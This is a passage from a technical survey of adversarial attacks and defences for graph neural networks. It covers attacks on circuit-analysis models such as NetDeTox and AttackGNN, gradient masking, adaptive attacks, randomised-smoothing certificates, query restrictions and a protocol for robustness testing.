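The language model plans the edit but does not write the new circuit, so a mistake in its reasoning should waste a query without breaking the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested NetDeTox with six language models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, LLaMA-4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted each pairing of a circuit with a language model as one case. NetDeTox succeeded in 23 of 24 cases against OMLA, 168 of 186 against GNN4IP and 141 of 144 against GNN-RE. The criteria for success were close to AttackGNN's. They did not test NetDeTox against TrojanSAINT.

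The next table shows how much larger the altered circuits were than the originals, averaged from the paper's results for each circuit.

| Tool | AttackGNN | NetDeTox, all six models | Best model | Worst model | Cases where NetDeTox added more area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMLA | 83% | 55% | 41% (GPT-5) | 65% (Qwen-3) | 2 of 24 |
| GNN4IP | 62% | 56% | 37% (DeepSeek-V3) | 75% (GPT-5) | 56 of 186 |
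| GNN-RE | 71% | 19% | 14% (Qwen-3) | 33% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 5 of 144 |

The advantage is large and consistent only for GNN-RE. Wang and colleagues' headline reductions of 41 percentage points for OMLA and 25 for GNN4IP come from the best language model for each tool. Over all six models, the reductions are 27 points for OMLA and 6 for GNN4IP.

Against GNN4IP, whether NetDeTox added less area than AttackGNN depended on the circuit. It added less in all 72 cases based on a circuit called c880, and often made the circuit smaller than the original. On the two other base circuits, it added more in about half of the cases. In the worst case, NetDeTox with GPT-5 added 229%, compared with 100% for AttackGNN. GPT-5 had the lowest average overhead for OMLA but the highest for GNN4IP, so a generally stronger language model does not reliably produce lower overhead.

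Part of the improvement may also come from the goal rather than the method, because NetDeTox's reward penalises extra area and AttackGNN's does not. Adding the same penalty to AttackGNN would make the comparison fairer. Neither study reports whether the altered circuits run as fast as the originals, although a circuit that computes the right function too slowly may be useless in a real chip.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of NetDeTox separately, but only against OMLA on one circuit. The full system added 21% to the circuit's area and needed 18 rounds. The language model alone was about as effective but added 42% to the area and needed 38 rounds. Reinforcement learning alone left OMLA at 56% accuracy after 49 rounds, just outside AttackGNN's definition of success.

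The paper also reports that NetDeTox needs up to 273 times fewer queries than AttackGNN. That ratio again uses the best language model, and it implies that AttackGNN made about 2,500 queries. If that total is for AttackGNN's whole training run, it covered about 75 circuits and circuit sets, or roughly 33 queries each. NetDeTox's averages range from 9 to 121 queries, so the real difference could be small.

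### Probing a circuit model before trusting it

A company that rents a circuit-analysis model may be unable to inspect it, but can still measure how easily the model's predictions change. *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) proposes a set of such measures for users who see only inputs and outputs. The simplest is the share of predictions that change when the tester perturbs the features. Others estimate how steeply the output changes when the features change slightly, or measure the gap between the top two classes or the smallest change that alters the prediction.

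They used this last measure to compare three Trojan detectors: their own GCN, TrojanSAINT, and HW2VEC (another GNN for hardware). Each detector was at least 92% accurate before the perturbations. The table shows the share of predictions that changed.

| What the model classifies | GCN | HW2VEC | TrojanSAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gates | 84% | 47% | 72% |
| Regions of a circuit | 10% | 6% | 45% |
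| Whole circuits | 29% | 79% | 93% |

No model was the most robust at every level. TrojanSAINT classified all 14 unaltered whole circuits correctly, but its prediction changed for 13 of them when they were perturbed. Models are easier to compare within a level than across levels, because the permitted perturbations were much larger for single gates than for whole circuits. In a separate task, identifying the type of each gate, the share ranged from 31% for the GCN to 47% for GIN, with GAT and GraphSAGE in between.

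The steepness measures predicted these changes poorly. TrojanSAINT's output was more than twice as steep as the GCN's in single-gate classification, but fewer of its predictions changed. In whole-circuit classification, the slopes of all three models were almost zero, but many predictions changed. A slope, like a structural gradient, may not reflect the effect of a larger change.

Like gradient attacks, these tests change the numbers that describe the gates without checking that any real circuit could have those numbers, so a perturbed gate might have 2.3 inputs. The results show how sensitive a model is to such changes, but not whether it would stay accurate if the circuit were rewritten without changing its function. Karn and colleagues leave the analysis of attacks like AttackGNN to future work.

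In *CircuitGate*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that threat. They rewrote 20 circuits with four standard procedures, proved that each new circuit matched the original, and compared the models' internal vectors for equivalent gates. Their similarity measure is 1 when the two sets of vectors match apart from rotation and scale. It averaged 0.67 for a GCN, 0.71 for GraphSAGE and 0.72 for a GAT. It was only 0.47 for DeepGate, an early model designed for circuits, so designing a model for circuits doesn't guarantee stability.

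Their own model, CircuitGate, scored 0.83. It gives each gate a summary of which circuit inputs can reach it, information that a few rounds of message passing may not provide. Its training also penalises predictions that break the rules of logic. For example, if two signals are 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are 1 must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, however the designer arranges the gates.

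CircuitGate also made the smallest errors when it estimated how similarly two gates behave in the rewritten circuits. The paper doesn't report errors for the same gate pairs before rewriting, so we can't tell how much accuracy each model lost. The GCN's error was almost identical after all four procedures, although its vectors shifted by different amounts, which suggests that much of the error wasn't caused by those shifts. The procedures were ordinary engineering steps, not chosen to mislead the model. An agent like AttackGNN's, which searches for the most harmful rewrites, would be a harder test.

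## Does a failed attack show that a graph model is robust?

A successful attack proves that a model can be fooled. A failed attack proves only that one search, with the information it had, found nothing. What a tester really wants to know is the model's worst-case accuracy, meaning its accuracy under the most harmful change within the budget. Real graphs allow too many changes to compute this directly, but two measurements bracket it:

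$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack tried}.$$

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks as an upper bound on robustness and certificates, which are mathematical guarantees, as a lower bound. If the strongest known attack leaves a model with 80% accuracy and a certificate covers 30% of the nodes, the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

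A weak attack makes the upper bound too high, as PR-BCD did in most of its comparisons with EvA. A mismatched surrogate has the same effect, as the tests on molecule classifiers showed. An attack can also fail because the defence has made the gradients unreliable, or because the tester chose target nodes that are unusually hard to attack.

### When a defence spoils the gradients

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker while its mistakes remain. Suppose a defender multiplies a model's raw class scores by 1,000 before the softmax. The predicted classes stay the same, and so do the edge changes that would alter them. But the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, so the cross-entropy gradient is zero for every correctly classified node. A gradient attack fails because it can't use zero gradients to rank edges, but a search that uses only predicted labels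 works as well as before.

One warning sign is a direct attack that does less harm than a transferred one. An attacker with full access can always reuse the transferred edges, so a well-run direct attack should do at least as much harm. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both ways against RobustGCN, a defence that represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a fixed vector. With two edges per target on Cora, edges chosen by attacking an ordinary GCN made RobustGCN misclassify 58.0% of targets, while edges chosen by attacking RobustGCN directly did so for 49.3%. The transferred attack did more harm at all five budgets in these evasion tests. RobustGCN's randomness may have weakened the direct attack by making the gradients noisy, but poor tuning would give the same result.

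The two versions of PR-BCD usually did similar amounts of harm across two defences and five networks. This could mean that the GCN was a good surrogate or that the direct attack was poor, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *GPromptShield* (2026) points out that most defences for graphs rely on a property that separates an attacker's edges from real ones. For example, Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes that have few features in common, because earlier attacks tended to connect dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows this can connect the target only to nodes that share enough features with it, so that the filter removes none of the new edges.

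Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They chose seven to test, one from nearly every category, before running any experiments. Breaking Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, while breaking SVD-GCN took three days.

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns, because the edges Nettack adds mostly affect the weaker ones. Ordinary Nettack therefore adds edges that the approximation removes. Gradients don't help much, because they become unstable when they pass through the approximation. Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the clean graph's approximation fixed during the attack and weighted each possible edge by how well it fitted the strong patterns. This gave them usable gradients for choosing edges, which they then tested on the unmodified defence. On Cora-ML,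 changing 2% of the edges reduced the defence's accuracy to below 24%.

Attacking ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains, needed a different fix. Edges that harmed one trained copy often failed against another that started from different random weights. The attackers solved this by training several copies and picking one at random for each gradient step.

Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set. Some advantage remained for GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features, and for Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. These results come mainly from two small citation networks and from defences published by 2022, so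 they don't show that newer defences fail too.

The study also produced a collection of altered graphs that developers can use as a quick test. If a new defence fails on any of these graphs, it isn't robust. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

Later work has found the same problem in newer models. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested defences for graph foundation models, which people train once and use on many graphs. One defence hardened a single part of the model, but an adaptive attacker switched to another part, and the attack's total success rate rose above its rate against the undefended model.

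Detecting attacked inputs worked better. The detector measured how far a model's internal vectors for an input lay from those for clean inputs. The detector's score was the probability that it would rank an attacked input as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the model GFT, the score was 1.00 against the ordinary attack and about 0.87 against an attacker who tried to avoid detection. For another model, GraphAny, the attacker could bring the score close to chance, but only by letting the attack's success rate fall from 37% to 12%. On a third model the score was only 0.66, so the detector is not a general solution.

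Gradient-free searches avoid much of this work. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call EvA adaptive because it scores each candidate on the defended model, including any filters or random steps. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the most effective attack on single nodes was a gradient-free method that repeatedly tried every possible edge flip and kept the most harmful one. Such a search can still fail because it is too short, but not because of a zero gradient.

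### A nearly random attack that beats the others

The crude baseline in the 2026 benchmark is called L1D-RND. It uses no gradients, no surrogate and no queries. For each edit, it chooses at random between two actions:

1. **Add an edge.** Draw a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target, and link the target to the one with the most neighbours.
2. **Delete an edge.** Draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours, and cut the link to the one with the highest influence score, which is the total size of the features of that neighbour and the nodes around it.

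L1D-RND was on average the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the three citation networks. Against defended models on the same networks, it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It was especially effective against GRAND, where it was the strongest in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The results for one edge per target on PubMed help explain this reversal. GNNGuard is a defence that gives little or no weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors. The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack fooled after training.

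| Attack | Undefended GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| PR-BCD | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| FGA | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| SGA | 34.3 | 3.5 |
| Nettack | 33.7 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 34.1 | 2.5 |

GNNGuard cut the success of the five gradient-based attacks by 86% to 93%, but L1D-RND's by only 40%. The gradient attacks probably chose the kind of edge that GNNGuard removes, because they optimized their edges for a GCN without such a filter. Ngo and colleagues suggest that L1D-RND gets past some defences because its edits don't look like those of a typical attack. Its deletions may also help, since a filter that removes edges can't restore deleted ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was unusually effective against both GNNGuard and GRAND.

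In the table, five sophisticated attacks did no better against GNNGuard than an almost random one, so their failure is poor evidence that GNNGuard is strong. The table doesn't show that it is weak either, because a success rate of 6.5% is still low and the gaps in the last column are small compared with the variation between runs. Ngo and colleagues say that attacks designed around each defence were outside the scope of their benchmark.

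L1D-RND is also fast, so there is little reason to leave a baseline like it out of a test. Attacking 50 Cora targets with one edge each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

### Targets and victims can flatter either side

Nodes with many neighbours are much harder to attack. In the benchmark's poisoning tests on citation networks, attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. The next table gives the average success of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against undefended models in the evasion tests.

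| Target's number of links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

Many earlier studies chose targets as Nettack does, taking some nodes that the model classifies confidently, some that it barely gets right and some at random. This method doesn't deliberately include well-connected nodes. When Ngo and colleagues added groups of the most and least connected nodes, attack success rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average. When PR-BCD attacked a GCN on PubMed with three edges, the success rate fell by 26 points.

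This doesn't mean that well-connected nodes are safe. Five new edges are five times as many as a node with one link already has, but only a third as many as a node with 15 has. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the budget in proportion to the target's links, and the number of edits needed to fool a model usually grew in the same proportion. With a budget of twice the number of links, their attacks succeeded against almost every target. A fixed budget makes sense if each fake edge requires money or effort from the attacker, while a proportional budget is better for testing whether an attack would stand out in the target's neighbourhood. Reporting results for only one type of budget can mislead readers about how robust well-connected nodes are.

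The result of an attack also depends on the victim's settings. Tuned models on Cora and Citeseer were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings, while a tuned GraphSAGE on PubMed was often harder. The L1D-RND baseline did about 9 points worse against tuned GIN and GraphSAGE models, so an untuned victim would have made it look better than it is.

Testing a model on the graph it trained on can also make it look more robust than it is. A model could store its answer for every node and ignore all later changes to the edges. It would seem perfectly robust but have no answer for a new customer or a new paper. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid this by keeping the test nodes out of the training graph. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes them, so its evasion results may overstate the robustness of any defence that partly memorizes the clean graph.

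### A perfect score from deleting every edge

GNNGuard was the best defence in the benchmark on the citation networks, where neighbours usually share a label. With one edge per target, attacks fooled it on about 5% of targets on average, compared with 28% for undefended models. With five edges, the averages were about 18% and 52%. RobustGCN did no better than no defence, averaging 29% with one edge and 56% with five.

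On Chameleon, where linked pages often belong to different classes, every attack on GNNGuard had a success rate of exactly zero, even with a larger budget. GNNGuard had pruned every edge because the neighbours were too dissimilar. Each prediction then depended only on the page's own features, so no change to the edges could affect it.

A model that no longer uses the graph is completely robust to edge attacks. The attack success rate doesn't show this problem, because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. It excludes the nodes that the model gets wrong because it ignores their neighbours.

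Mujkanovic and colleagues compare each model's accuracy under attack with that of a simple network that sees only the features, and give credit only for the improvement over that network. Without this comparison, deleting the whole graph would count as the ideal defence. If the simple network has an accuracy of 60%, a defence that stays at 61% under every attack gets almost no credit, while one that starts at 82% and falls to 70% gets much more.

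### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The most common kind for graph models comes from randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on thousands of randomly altered copies of the graph. An attacker who changes a few edges can shift the votes by only a limited amount, because the random alterations often hide those changes.

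Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none. On the clean graph, a node gets 90% of its votes for class A and 10% for class B. An attacker then adds $r$ edges. With probability $0.8^r$, the noise deletes all of them, and the votes split as they would have without the attack. For the remaining copies, the defender assumes the worst case, in which every vote goes to B. Class A therefore keeps at least $0.9 \times 0.8^r$ of the votes.

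| Edges added | Smallest share for A | Largest share for B | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 28.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 57.6% | 42.4% | Yes |
| 3 | 46.1% | 53.9% | No |

No choice of two added edges can change the node's class. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the edges, so it covers gradient attacks, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. The guarantee doesn't extend to three added edges, but a successful attack with three may not exist. A similar argument guarantees that deleting any seven edges can't change the class, because the noise would usually have deleted those edges anyway.

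In practice the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use 10,000 random graphs and accept a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,000 of the 10,000 votes are for A, the defender can conclude that A's true share is at least about 89%. In the example, the guarantee then still covers two added edges, but only six deleted edges instead of seven. Sampling also requires running the model 10,000 times instead of once.

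The larger drawback is lower accuracy. A guarantee against many added edges requires noise that also adds edges, and most pairs of nodes in a graph are unlinked. On Cora-ML, adding each missing edge with probability 0.1 would create about 394,000 random edges, or roughly 50 for every real one. Lai and colleagues report that noise at this level reduces accuracy to below 50%.

On Citeseer, ordinary smoothing had an accuracy of 14.7%, whether or not predictions had to be guaranteed against 20 added edges. Every correct prediction therefore had a certificate, but the model did no better than guessing among six classes, and a model that always gives the same answer is easy to certify.

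AuditVotes recovers most of the lost accuracy. Before each vote, it compares the nodes' features to remove edges that look random and restore edges that seem to be missing, and it ignores votes in which the model has low confidence. Lai and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds after this filtering. Certified accuracy on Citeseer rose to 72.6%, with less than 1% more computing time. However, the citation networks used in the tests suit repairs based on features. On a graph like Chameleon, the guarantees would still be valid, but the repairs might well remove useful edges, as GNNGuard did.

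A simpler kind of certificate needs no random sampling. The defender sorts the edges into fixed groups, runs the model on each group separately and takes a vote. Each edge belongs to one group, so changing an edge can switch at most one vote. If 15 groups vote 11 to 4 for class A, changing any three edges leaves A ahead by at least 8 to 7, but changing four could reverse the result. The drawback is that each run uses only a fifteenth of the edges. Lai and colleagues applied their repairs to a method of this type on a graph of more than two million nodes.

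All these guarantees apply to the voting model, not the original one. A certificate for edges between existing nodes does not cover altered features or injected nodes. A stable prediction can also be wrong, so researchers report the share of nodes that are both certified and correct.

The guarantee is also relative to the graph the defender starts with, which is how EvA could attack certificates without breaking them. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applied smoothing to models whose graphs Metattack had already poisoned. There, a certificate shows that further changes won't alter a prediction, but not that the earlier poisoning did no harm. A guarantee against poisoning must also cover training, which *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) addresses.

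### Hiding scores, limiting queries and concealing the design

A model's owner can also make attacks harder without changing the model by restricting what outsiders can see. Each restriction stops some of the attacks in this literature but has no effect on others.

| Restriction | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Return only labels | G2A2C, TEANI, GRABNEL, the bandit attack, and EvA against a single node | Metattack and Nettack through a surrogate; RL-S2V; EvA against many nodes; label-only node injection |
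| Limit the number of queries | EvA, and reinforcement learning agents that train on the victim | All surrogate attacks; L1D-RND; to a lesser extent GRABNEL and the bandit attack, which need few queries |
| Conceal the architecture | Attacks that rely on a GCN's gradients, if the victim is a different kind of model | All searches that query the victim; L1D-RND; Nettack on citation networks, where it transfers well |

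Even with all three in place, an attacker can still use a surrogate, a random baseline and whatever they can learn from a few labels. All three also don't affect an attacker who poisons the training data and never queries the model.

The best measurements of these restrictions come from tests of model extraction, which an attacker can use to get a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that the strongest extraction methods, with a medium number of queries, produced surrogates that matched the victim's predictions on more than 90% of nodes in most of their ten graphs. Most defences did not prevent this. Rounding the scores removes information that some methods use, but others use only the labels.

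Detecting suspicious queries can make a service less accurate for honest users. On Cora, a service that returned only labels had an accuracy of 79.6%. Accuracy fell to 40.2% with PRADA, which looks for unusual query patterns, and to 41.0% with another detector that gives misleading answers to suspicious queries. A third method kept accuracy at 79.8%, so the loss is avoidable, but a defender has to check for it. Zhao and colleagues also leave open how to detect an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts.

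These restrictions can be worth having because they make attacks take more effort. They don't remove the model's mistakes, so they shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. The owner should test the model without them, with full access to scores and gradients.

### A test protocol

A developer who wants a failed attack to mean something could test a model as follows:

1. **Prepare the victims.** Tune the model on clean validation data, keep the test nodes out of the training graph for evasion tests, and train at least five copies from different random weights. Include an undefended GCN and a network that ignores the edges for comparison.
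2. **Choose varied targets.** Draw one group at random to estimate the overall success rate. Add separate groups with few links, many links, high confidence and low confidence, and report each group on its own. When comparing victims, use nodes that all of them classify correctly.
3. **Set two budgets.** Use a fixed number of edges and a number proportional to each target's links. If the object is a circuit or a program, allow only edits that preserve its function.
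4. **Attack through several surrogates.** Use at least a GCN, a GAT, a GraphSAGE and a copy of the victim's own architecture.
5. **Attack the victim directly.** Run a gradient attack on the complete defended model, replacing any step that has no useful gradient, and then test the edits on the original. If a transferred attack does better, look for gradient masking.
6. **Run a gradient-free search.** Use EvA for many nodes at once, or try every single edge flip for individual targets.
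7. **Include naive baselines.** Run L1D-RND and random edits near the target.
8. **Equalize the queries.** Give every method that queries the victim the same total, including the queries used to train an agent, and give the random edits the same number of tries. Repeat with a small and a large limit, such as 50 and 10,000 queries per target.
9. **Keep the strongest result.** For each target and budget, count the model as fooled if any attack succeeded. For poisoning, also retrain on the clean graph and report how many of the same targets the model then gets wrong by chance.

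The report should give clean accuracy next to accuracy under attack, along with certified accuracy if a certificate is available. It should also state the number of targets. If every attack fails on 50 randomly chosen nodes, the same attacks could still succeed on up to about 6% of all such nodes, at 95% confidence. Only a certificate can bound the success rate of an attack that wasn't tested.
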